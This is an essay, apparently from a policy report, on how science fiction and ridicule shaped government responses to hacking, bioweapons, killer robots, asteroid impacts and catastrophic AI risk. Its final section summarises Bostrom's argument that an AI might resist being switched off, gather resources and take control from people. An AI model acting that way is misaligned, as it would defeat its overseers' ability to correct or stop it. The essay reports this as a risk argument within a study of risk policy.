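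Vessey could answer so quickly because his staff gave the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned other countries could one day do the same to America. He was also a friend of Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In April 1967 Ware had warned that anyone with certain skills could get into a shared computer network and move around it at will.

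The government had postponed dealing with Ware's warning. According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Lawrence Roberts, the chief scientist of the Pentagon's first computer network, begged his superiors not to impose a security requirement. He compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles, and said the Russians would need decades to build anything similar. Roberts was right about the Russians, but in the meantime networks spread across the country without built-in security, and security became harder to add later.

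Ware's warning reached Reagan through Hollywood, partly by luck. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had asked Ware whether a military computer would accept outside calls. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Lasker, whose parents were old friends of the Reagans, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged the Camp David screening through Nancy Reagan. An aide at the screening remembers that she was the first to ask whether the film's plot could really happen.

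The government might have acted without the film. The Pentagon had already opened a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. In summer 1983, the FBI identified a group of young people in Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. A House subcommittee made its own recommendations on computer security, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found that the directive broadly agreed with them. The film probably sped up a policy already in development, and Reagan's question gave officials a reason to finish it.

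The film had a more visible influence in Congress. According to MEL Magazine, committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and lawmakers described it as realistic. Congress passed the first of these laws in 1984 and a broader one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in 1986.

Reagan's directive put the NSA in charge of protecting private computers as well as the government's. Representative Jack Brooks, who didn't want a spy agency involved in Americans' daily lives, got a law passed to override it. The subject then disappeared from high-level politics. When intruders broke into government computers about a dozen years later, senior officials did not remember the directive and were shocked by what they took to be a new threat.

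### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's 1997 novel *The Cobra Event* is about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. In the strong version of the story, Bill Clinton read it, was frightened and started a programme against biological weapons. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) attributed his enthusiasm largely to the novel, citing the *New York Times*. The cartoonist Ted Rall had already drawn the president explaining that the book was much more frightening than the memo. In *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998*, lobbyists notice the effect of fiction on Clinton, and his aides slip John Grisham novels into his reading.

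Official records from the time describe a more ordinary process. On 10 April 1998, Clinton met senior foreign policy advisers and some of the government's leading experts on genetic engineering and biological weapons. His press secretary said Clinton had wanted a thorough briefing (USIS Washington File, *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons*, 1998). On 22 May, Clinton announced plans to prepare for a biological attack.

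Clinton gave his own account in the White House's *Interview of the President by the New York Times* (1999). When reporters asked how he had become interested, he began with real attacks, including the bombing of the World Trade Center and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. He then cited the size of the Soviet Union's chemical and biological programmes and brought up novels himself, saying that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". He said *The Cobra Event* had especially interested him because Preston's sources seemed fairly credible.

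The dates support Clinton's account. He had an obvious reason to emphasise his other sources, since cartoonists mocked him for making policy from a thriller, but Congress had passed a law in 1996, a year before the novel came out, to train city emergency services for chemical and biological attacks. The novel may have made Clinton more interested, but it can't have started the policy.

*Technology Review* called the policy an "exaggerated response to a work of science fiction". The novel was a weak reason to spend the money, but the Soviet stocks existed regardless. It would have been fairer to ask whether the money was going to the right precautions. In 1999, Clinton said that a group would very probably try to use or threaten to use chemical or biological weapons within a few years. He was right. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died, though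 the attack was far smaller than the one in the novel.

Clinton also knew he could not expect much credit. He told the reporters he would be "the happiest man on earth" if, in twenty years, critics could call him a kook because nothing had happened.

### When the story chooses the remedy

A film or novel can get a real danger onto the agenda and still lead officials to the wrong precaution. Clinton told the *New York Times* that he was most interested in containing biological agents quickly, because an infection could spread, but anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. The intruder in *WarGames* is a bright teenager, and Congress made such intrusions a crime, which does little to stop a foreign intelligence service. However, the Milwaukee case showed that young hackers were a real problem, so Congress may not have made that choice because of the film.

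Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, made the strongest version of this argument in *Colliding Worlds* (2007). She examined how a small group of astronomers promoted the idea that an asteroid might destroy civilisation. In her account, they drew on stories in which technology saves the world from a threat in the sky. Such a story needs someone to destroy the threat, and Mellor argues that this "narrative imperative" led the astronomers towards military solutions. Despite worries about weapons in space, they repeatedly met scientists from Reagan's missile defence programme to discuss ways of stopping an asteroid.

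If Mellor is right, the story influenced how the astronomers thought about responding to asteroids, as well as how they explained their findings to the public. Astronomers usually only observe things, but once they described an asteroid as an enemy approaching the Earth, it seemed natural to ask what could shoot it down, and weapons designers had the most experience with that.

But the astronomers could have ended up at the same meetings because of physics rather than fiction. Pushing a large asteroid off course takes an enormous amount of energy, and if there is little warning, a nuclear explosive may be the only device that can supply it. The weapons scientists had their own motive, since they needed new work as the Cold War ended. Mellor shows that the scientists' proposals resembled the stories, but not that the stories caused them. The outcome also resembled the stories less than the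 proposals did, since governments ended up spending money on telescopes.

Her argument is still a useful warning about how officials choose between options. A story usually has one threat and one solution, whereas the cost-loss rule requires officials to compare several precautions. Officials can also neglect alternatives without fiction's influence. In 1976, Ford's advisers had a real pandemic in mind and hardly discussed a middle course.

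### Testing the "killer robots" label

Presidents' reactions to films can't show whether the label "science fiction" changes most people's minds. The best experiment on this question concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2013, a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to get these weapons banned. Supporters of the weapons accused the campaigners of using popular films to scare the public.

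Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation in a study published in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they already had the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's views.

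Neither the label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Each half had only about 500 people, so a difference of up to six percentage points could easily have been chance. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the reminder but not a small one. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they answered the film questions first.

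Viewers choose what they watch, so the link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons doesn't show that films change people's minds. The stronger reaction to the reminder is better evidence, because the researchers decided who got the film questions first. But it appeared in only a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common. When people explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

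An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" did not change public support for a ban, although it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that more people supported autonomous weapons when he presented them as necessary. An argument about the weapons' purpose therefore seems to have influenced people more than a name borrowed from films.

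Carpenter also interviewed leaders of the campaign and observed its main events for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*. The campaigners used the term "killer robots" to draw attention to a complicated subject, and journalists illustrated their articles with pictures of robots from the *Terminator* films. Opponents could mock the name, but it did not keep the subject out of government. Diplomats held their first United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, about a year after the campaign began.

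Research on AI suggests that people can picture a film scenario vividly without expecting it to happen. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half of them before ChatGPT came out and half after. Asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many named *The Terminator*, and about a third of all the students used a film as shorthand, as in "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. In a separate part of the interview, most said they did not expect the films to come true, but thought that milder versions of the same problems might be real.

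The students recognised the plot, discounted the extreme parts and kept the underlying worry, which is not what the common belief predicts. This wasn't an experiment, so nobody can tell what they would have said if they had grown up without those films.

Films can also make people more comfortable with a technology. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterward than people who watched a different film. Those who understood the robots more clearly also tended to feel more connected to them.

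All of these studies involved members of the public. To test directly whether a resemblance to science fiction makes officials dismiss a risk, researchers could give civil servants the same technical briefing on a new danger, mention a similar film in half of the copies, and compare how much the two groups wanted to spend on addressing it.

### France hires novelists

The French defence ministry used science fiction deliberately. In 2019 it started the Red Team Défense, a group of science fiction writers and illustrators, to imagine threats France could face between 2030 and 2060. The ministry has to plan that far ahead because a nuclear submarine takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one being designed in 2022 will face the conflicts of the 2070s.

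According to *La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022), the writers had no military experience and were free to choose their subjects. They started from something people had considered unthinkable and worked out its consequences. Université PSL in Paris ran the project and provided scientists to explain the current state of a technology, while military staff taught the writers how the armed forces operate. The writers delivered several scenarios a year to the armed forces. The ministry published some of them online and classified part of the work as secret.

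The scenarios had to be plausible. Roussié and colleagues, who worked on the project, say military readers would otherwise have argued about whether the story was possible and never discussed how to respond. To keep the scenes vivid without inviting ridicule, the ministry had experts check the stories before officials saw them, as Ware had done for *WarGames*.

In one of the first scenarios, "P-Nation", rising seas and spreading deserts drive millions of people from their homes. Some of those refused entry by other countries build floating cities, declare themselves a nation and live partly by raiding the coast. A later scenario concerns information warfare. According to Université PSL, one of the last two, which the ministry presented at the Banque de France in June 2023, features an army whose soldiers learn skills instantly from brain implants.

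It is hard to trace any decision to these stories. Roussié and colleagues point out that "P-Nation", which the ministry presented in December 2020, was topical, and mention a January 2021 report on climate change and armed forces and the ministry's new energy strategy. But the strategy came before the scenario and the report only a month after, so neither is likely to have resulted from it. Roussié and colleagues claim only that fiction makes such problems feel more immediate.

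A speaker from the ministry's innovation agency told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale that Covid-19 had resembled one of the Red Team's scenarios. This is weak evidence of foresight, because a team that invents many disasters will sometimes come close to a real one, and pandemics were already on other governments' lists of risks. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if the agency could show that the scenario had changed something before the virus arrived.

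Some decisions may be in the classified work. The ministry wanted the writers to surprise officers who were used to extrapolating from the past, and never asked them for predictions. *The French army's Red Team program* describes the project as a bet on "dysperformativity", the idea that describing a future can help to prevent it. Success is therefore hard to recognise, because a threat that never appears may have been prevented or may never have been coming. The ministry could still have recorded which plans officers changed after reading a scenario, and why.

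In 2016 the US Marine Corps' Warfighting Laboratory published *Science Fiction Futures*, three stories set between 2030 and 2045. Unlike the French programme, it had service members write the stories, with help from professional novelists including Max Brooks, who wrote *World War Z*. Marines know more about how a real unit might fail, but the French writers had less reason to protect the armed forces' existing plans. Both programmes wrote for readers who had already agreed to take the stories seriously, so neither shows how to persuade an official inclined to dismiss them.

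Scientists have also used films to reach the public directly. David Kirby, who studies science in film, told MEL Magazine that many scientific advisers work on films hoping to frighten people into supporting their cause. His examples include *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic, and two 1998 asteroid films whose advisers wanted to reduce the giggle factor. *Contagion* came out eight years before the UK failed to prepare for a new coronavirus, so a realistic film is not enough by itself.

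### Why the presidents got answers

On this evidence, a warning that looks like science fiction is easier to mock, but the resemblance seldom decides whether a government acts on it. Lawmakers smiled at Reagan and a cartoonist mocked Clinton, but both presidents acted anyway. Fiction seems to have drawn their attention to dangers that specialists had already identified.

That conclusion depends on a few famous cases, which people remember because government action followed. The Reagans watched films at Camp David most weekends, and hardly any led to a directive. Mark Weinberg, the aide who attended the *WarGames* screening, denies that films shaped Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union.

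The stories that did have an effect had support from experts. Vessey could take Reagan's question to someone who knew how governments broke into one another's communications, and Clinton could call in geneticists. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) gave readers an equally vivid picture of tiny machines out of control, shortly before the British government commissioned its report on nanotechnology. The working group still set grey goo aside. Fiction had made the danger easy to imagine, but there was no expert to confirm it.

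Rank also protected the two presidents from ridicule. Nobody could refuse to answer Reagan's question just because it came from a Matthew Broderick film. A junior analyst would have risked much more by asking it.

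## How asteroid impacts went from a joke to a government programme

In the 1990s, an official who brought up asteroid impacts could expect people to laugh. Martin France, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, called this the giggle factor in *Planetary Defense* (2000). He described senior military people and scientists raising their eyebrows at the subject everywhere from cocktail parties to budget hearings. Even people who wanted to protect the Earth from asteroids joked about the threat, though they would never have joked about an epidemic or a war.

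The term also covers what officials risk by taking such a subject seriously in public. Anyone who sponsored asteroid defence had to request money for something that sounded funny and might not be needed for centuries. In 1998 Air Force Space Command listed 65 capabilities it lacked and ranked detecting Earth-crossing objects no higher than 53rd. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's ten-year plan did not mention asteroids.

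The same government is now building a space telescope, at a cost of about $1.6 billion, solely to find dangerous asteroids and comets.

### Was the laughter justified?

Scepticism was fairly reasonable until 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues argued that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico, about 180 kilometres across, as the probable site. Some of the change in official attitudes therefore came from better evidence.

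By 1994 the astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison had estimated that an American had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an impact, roughly the same as the chance of dying in an air accident. The estimate was this high, even though impacts had killed hardly anyone in recorded history, because a single large one could kill so many people. Suppose an asteroid big enough to kill a quarter of humanity strikes once every 500,000 years. Someone who lives for 75 years then has a chance of 75/500,000 × 1/4, or about 1 in 27,000, of dying that way.

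In a country of 260 million people, a lifetime risk of 1 in 20,000 amounts to about 170 deaths a year on average. The estimate was uncertain, partly because astronomers had found only a small fraction of the large asteroids near the Earth, but an inexpensive search would reduce that uncertainty.

### A plan that was ready before the comet

In March 1989 an asteroid called 1989 FC passed within two lunar distances of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The next year Congress told NASA to hold two workshops, one on detecting such objects and one on intercepting them. The House science committee used the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule, writing that the chance of a large impact was extremely small but the consequences were so large that it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat" (reproduced in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements*, 2008).

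In 1992, the detection workshop proposed a network of six telescopes. In *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, Landis, Johnson and Fast put the cost at about $50 million for equipment, plus $10 million to $15 million a year for operation. The astronomers named the plan Spaceguard, after a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* that governments set up only after an asteroid has devastated northern Italy.

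NASA officials presented the plan to Congress in March 1993 and suggested $3 million for the first year. France reports that NASA provided much less than $1 million, barely enough to keep the existing American searches going, and no telescopes were bought.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter while people around the world watched on television and the internet. Congress held hearings and asked for another study, led by the geologist Gene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers. His group proposed finding 90 percent of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within 15 years, at a cost of about $60 million. That was $4 million a year, compared with about $12 million for Spaceguard, because the group wanted only two large new telescopes and planned to add modern electronic detectors to smaller ones.

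The political scientist Thomas Birkland would call the comet a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), he used the term for a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event does more to change policy when an organised group is ready to use it. Earthquake scientists used each new earthquake to argue for prevention. No comparable group did this for hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief.

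Asteroids fit this account well. The astronomers already had a costed plan when the comet hit Jupiter. The collision brought them much more attention than new evidence, since scientists already knew that comets and asteroids hit planets, and Jupiter's enormous gravity means it is hit far more often than the Earth.

But the comet led to little funding. Astronomers knew of 188 large near-Earth objects before Shoemaker's report, and they found only 40 more between July 1995 and April 1998.

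### Three scares and a hearing in 1998

On 11 March 1998 the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations, sent astronomers a message about 1997 XF11, an object nearly a kilometre wide that seemed to have a chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. The centre wanted colleagues to make more observations, but the news spread and many reporters suggested that the Earth was doomed. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then analysed the available data more thoroughly and found that an impact in 2028 was "essentially impossible" (JPL, *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects*, 2018).

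Two asteroid films followed that summer, *Deep Impact* in May and *Armageddon* in July. Between their releases, on 21 May, a House subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids. Its chairman, the California Republican Dana Rohrabacher, was angry that NASA had not paid for the search that Shoemaker's group had recommended. Vice President Al Gore wanted a satellite that would send back a continuous picture of the Earth, and NASA had meanwhile moved $50 million to it. Rohrabacher called the satellite a "harebrained idea" that might be useful for people who wanted to "watch from a distance as the Earth is being pulverized by asteroids".

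Rohrabacher had a partisan reason to attack Gore, but his comparison was fair, because $50 million would have covered most of the 15-year search Shoemaker's group proposed. He had long supported asteroid detection, and George Brown, a California Democrat who had chaired the full science committee, was another early supporter. Members of both parties could therefore keep pressing NASA after reporters lost interest.

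NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre within ten years, and opened an office at JPL that summer to coordinate the work. The false alarm, the films and the hearing came within four months of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. NASA may also have agreed because the job had just become easier.

### Old telescopes and borrowed detectors

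The Air Force had paid for a new prototype electronic detector for its satellite-tracking telescopes. In early 1998 it began using one of these systems in New Mexico to look for asteroids, in a programme called LINEAR. By 2000 LINEAR was doing about half of the world's asteroid scanning, and astronomers had found more than 110 large near-Earth objects since April 1998, at over three times the previous monthly rate.

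NASA had no money for a new network, so it modified existing telescopes that astronomers seldom used. Landis and colleagues count 15 ground-based telescopes that have searched the sky since 1998, most of them old and in need of refurbishing. NASA's inspector general put the programme's 2009 budget at only $4 million. The astronomers reached the 90 percent goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

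The search was very good value on the estimates of the time. If it prevented only one in 20 of the estimated average of 170 deaths a year, it would have cost less than $500,000 per life saved, at $4 million a year. American agencies routinely accept precautions that cost several million dollars per life saved. Deflecting an asteroid would have cost more, but NASA would have had to pay for that only if someone found one on a collision course. NASA's failure to find $3 million for Spaceguard in 1993 is therefore hard to defend as sound scepticism.

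The search also partly vindicated the sceptics. In 2000 astronomers thought there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre. The estimate is now at most 1,000, and none of those found so far is on course to hit the Earth. Finding the asteroids removed most of the known danger without anyone having to deflect one. Believers and sceptics both had reason to support the search, since it would either identify a threat or show that people had exaggerated it.

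The astronomers' work with the military caused political problems. In 1997 President Clinton vetoed the money for Clementine II, an Air Force mission to intercept an asteroid, because many in his administration thought it was a disguised prototype for a missile interceptor. France found the suspicion reasonable. Mellor's complaint about the astronomers' links with weapons designers was therefore political as well as literary, and the cheap search succeeded partly because telescopes did not raise the same suspicion.

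### The target in law that NASA missed

In 2003, a NASA study team recommended expanding the search to objects at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region. Rohrabacher introduced a bill to require this and named it after Brown, who had died in 1999. Congress passed it as part of a larger law in 2005 and gave NASA 15 years to find 90 percent of these objects.

Congress had written the deadline into law, but NASA missed it by a wide margin. Astronomers had found about 44 percent of the objects by late 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). NASA met the earlier goal, for objects a kilometre wide, but JPL describes that goal as a congressional "request", so it may not have been legally binding.

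The second job was much harder because about 25,000 objects are at least 140 metres across, 25 times the number of kilometre-wide ones, and they are fainter. Old telescopes were no longer adequate, and Congress did not provide enough money for new ones. In 2013 NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, told Congress that at current budgets the agency would be ten years late.

NASA also had no obvious way to choose a mission whose purpose was safety. JPL had designed a space telescope called NEOCam to find asteroids by their heat, which works even on dark ones. NASA made it compete against purely scientific missions and did not select it in the 2015 competition. The agency later moved the project, now called NEO Surveyor, into planetary defence, where managers could judge it by how many hazardous asteroids it would find.

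The law still had an effect, because anyone could compare the percentage of asteroids found with the 90 percent target and see that NASA was behind. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) cited the congressional targets in a letter asking for at least $320 million for NEO Surveyor. If the law had only required NASA to take asteroids seriously, they would have had little basis for complaint.

### Chelyabinsk and the money that followed

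On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 440,000 tons of TNT. The blast broke windows across the region and injured more than 1,600 people. Nobody had detected the asteroid beforehand because it approached from the direction of the Sun. A larger asteroid passed close to the Earth the same day, but astronomers had predicted that one many months earlier.

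The Chelyabinsk asteroid, unlike the comet of 1994, hurt people, so it fits Birkland's idea much more clearly. Congress held a hearing the following month. When a member asked what could be done about an asteroid due in three weeks, Bolden answered that people should pray. He was making a serious point, since he and the White House science adviser, John Holdren, expected a deflection campaign to take four or five years to mount.

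*A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) notes that NASA took formal responsibility for planetary defence in 2016, after the explosion. That January it opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which oversees the search, issues warnings and leads government planning for an impact. The three-year delay suggests that the explosion was not the only cause. Funding for the search had begun to grow before the explosion, partly because President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. According to NASA's inspector general, the budget rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The inspector general also criticised NASA for leaving one official to run a loose collection of projects, which gave the agency another reason to create an office.

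The new office soon had a mission to test a defence, and in September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. The collision shortened the asteroid's 12-hour orbit by about half an hour, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had required to call the test a success. The test showed that a spacecraft could move an asteroid of roughly the size named in the 2005 law, but the same push might not work on every asteroid because their density and structure vary.

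### How to announce a small chance

Astronomers learned from the false alarm over 1997 XF11 to check one another's calculations before announcing that an asteroid might hit the Earth. Chodas later stressed "the importance of peer review before public statements like these are made". JPL built a system called Sentry that continually calculates the chance of impact over the next century for every known near-Earth object and publishes the results. In 1999 astronomers also adopted the Torino scale, which rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 according to its chance of impact and the energy it would release.

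NASA used the improved arrangements after astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 53 to 67 metres wide, in December 2024. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose above 1 percent in January 2025, reached 3.1 percent on 18 February, and fell to 0.0004 percent by the end of that month.

The rise and fall did not mean that anyone had made a mistake. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths. Suppose the range is 100 times as wide as the Earth, with the Earth somewhere inside it, and every path is equally likely. The chance of impact is then 1 percent. If new observations narrow the range to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3 percent. For about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3 percent, further observations should narrow the range until the Earth lies outside it, and the chance then drops to almost nothing.

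With 1997 XF11, by contrast, a better analysis of the existing observations showed that there had never been a real chance of an impact in 2028. People outside astronomy could easily confuse the two cases, because both produced frightening headlines about an impact that was later ruled out. Publishing the estimates throughout, and explaining why they will probably fall, lets the public tell an early estimate from a mistaken one.

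Officials had also decided in advance how to respond. If the chance of impact exceeded 1 percent, NASA had to notify other government agencies, an international network of observers and a group of space agencies that plans deflection missions. This was the first time NASA had used the formal procedure, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). NASA's acting administrator had to brief officials of the new Trump administration who had been in their jobs for only a few weeks. Because the rule already required NASA to act, none of them had to decide whether an asteroid was a serious enough subject to discuss.

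### Paying for the space telescope

NEO Surveyor has so far survived an unusually hostile period for NASA's science budget. The White House's 2026 request would have cut planetary science by almost a third but slightly increased planetary defence to $304.2 million, including $266.3 million for the telescope, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress raised the telescope's funding to $300 million.

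Political attitudes to asteroid impacts have changed as much as the funding. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60 percent of Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while 12 percent said the same about sending people to the Moon. In February 2025 Jared Isaacman, who has since become NASA's administrator, called planetary defence "disproportionately underfunded relative to the likelihood and magnitude of the associated risks". According to R&D World, he said that NASA's much smaller 2027 budget request still supports the telescope.

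In May 2026 a House committee approved at least $283.7 million for the asteroid programme in 2027 while cutting NASA's science budget by $1.3 billion, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget in mid-November.

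NASA has promised to launch NEO Surveyor by June 2028 and is aiming for September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade was ready. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in 2026 that the project had little money in reserve and that problems with its detectors and a test chamber had used up time. Even if the launch goes well, astronomers expect to need up to a decade of further searching, with help from large ground-based telescopes, to reach 90 percent. They would then meet the 2020 target in about 2037.

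The case for this telescope is less clear-cut than the case for the first search. Holdren told Congress that a 140-metre asteroid would release the energy of 50 to 500 million tons of TNT, and that the chance of such an impact was about 1 in 30,000 a year, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013). Over a century, that is about 1 in 300. Suppose the telescope raises the share of these objects that astronomers have found from 44 to 90 percent, and that governments can prevent all the damage from any they find in time. It would then prevent 46 percent of the expected loss. With a life-cycle cost of $1.595 billion, it breaks even if the average impact would do about $1 trillion of damage:

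1/300 × 0.46 × $1.04 trillion ≈ $1.595 billion

An impact on a large city could easily cost more than that, counting the deaths. But most of the Earth is ocean or thinly populated land, where the damage would usually be much smaller. In 1908 an asteroid flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest at Tunguska in Siberia and killed few people, if any. Discounting future losses at 3.5 percent a year would raise the break-even damage to nearly $4 trillion. The calculation also attributes to the telescope alone work that it will share with observatories on the ground, but it leaves out the smaller asteroids that the telescope will find, which strike more often.

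A reasonable official could therefore question whether NEO Surveyor is worth its price, but the search that NASA neglected in 1993 was worth its cost under almost any assumptions. The government is now paying for a more doubtful investment than the one it laughed at, which suggests that the giggle factor influenced the earlier decision more than the costs and benefits did.

### What is different about a new technology

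Astronomers estimate the odds of an asteroid impact using physics and counts of asteroids. Yeomans and Chodas could correct the mistake about 1997 XF11 because everyone accepted the same laws of motion and could use the same observations. Experts who disagree about an engineered virus or a future AI system have no agreed equation to settle the argument, and they cannot find and list future dangers the way astronomers do with telescopes.

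Nobody profits from approaching asteroids either, so no lobbyist argues that warnings about them are exaggerated. Planetary defence threatens no industry and creates business for some. France noted that many organisations would gladly accept a share of a budget worth billions of dollars. Restricting a profitable technology, by contrast, creates opponents with money and expertise, and a minister may find it hard to tell their sound objections from their self-interested ones.

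The number of asteroids also stays much the same while governments hesitate. If a civilisation-threatening impact happens once in 500,000 years, the five years between the Spaceguard briefing and the 1998 goal carried a risk of about 1 in 100,000. A five-year delay in responding to a new technology could matter far more, because the technology may become more powerful and more people may come to depend on it.

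The 1 percent rule for notifying other agencies would be easier to adapt. Officials who cannot agree on the chance of a disaster could still choose a result in advance, such as a dangerous system passing a laboratory test, and commit to meeting when somebody reports it. They would lack the orbital calculations that make 1 percent mean the same thing to everyone, so some of those meetings would probably be about false alarms.

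## How lawmakers' view of catastrophic AI risk changed, 2014 to 2026

Experts who disagree about whether AI might destroy humanity have no measurements comparable to those of an asteroid's orbit. They mostly argue about superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

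In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued at length that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being malicious. A system pursuing almost any goal, he reasoned, would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If it were much more capable than people, it might take control from them even if its designers had got its goal only slightly wrong. In 2014 this was a subject for philosophers and a few technologists. By the end of 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

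### From the 2016 report to the briefing-room joke

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which Barack Obama's White House published in October 2016, concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Experts in industry thought that AI as versatile as a person was at least decades away. White House officials also argued that the right policies for the next few years were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because work on the safety and security of existing systems would help in either case. They recommended that the government watch for technical milestones and report on them regularly.

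The officials gave their reasons and a way to reopen the question, so they were not dismissing the risk. But their argument about near-term policy holds only if a government can change course quickly once the milestones are reached, and regulators, inspectors and treaties take years to set up.

British parliamentarians were similarly cautious. In 2016 the House of Commons science committee decided that it was too soon to regulate the whole field of AI, but wanted scrutiny of its ethical and legal effects to begin at once. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that popular culture's portrayals of AI were "light-years away" from a more mundane reality. But it also addressed the worry behind those portrayals, proposing that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

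The best-known case of ridicule came at a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Time* had just published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for two decades. He argued that if anyone built superhuman AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the phrase and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People laughed, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, then said the government was working on AI's risks. Doocy had phrased the question as a joke, so the laughter is weak evidence of what officials believed, but the exchange does show that an official could avoid the question at little risk.

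At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs. He replaced an unfamiliar danger with a familiar one, though he didn't mock the warning. He later changed his mind and said that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy".

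Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so officials could no longer assume that only cranks held this view.

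### Bletchley and the retreat of 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. An aide told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said the week before that humanity might lose control of AI in the most extreme cases, though he didn't think people needed to lose sleep over it.

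The Bletchley declaration was not binding, and attitudes soon changed. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

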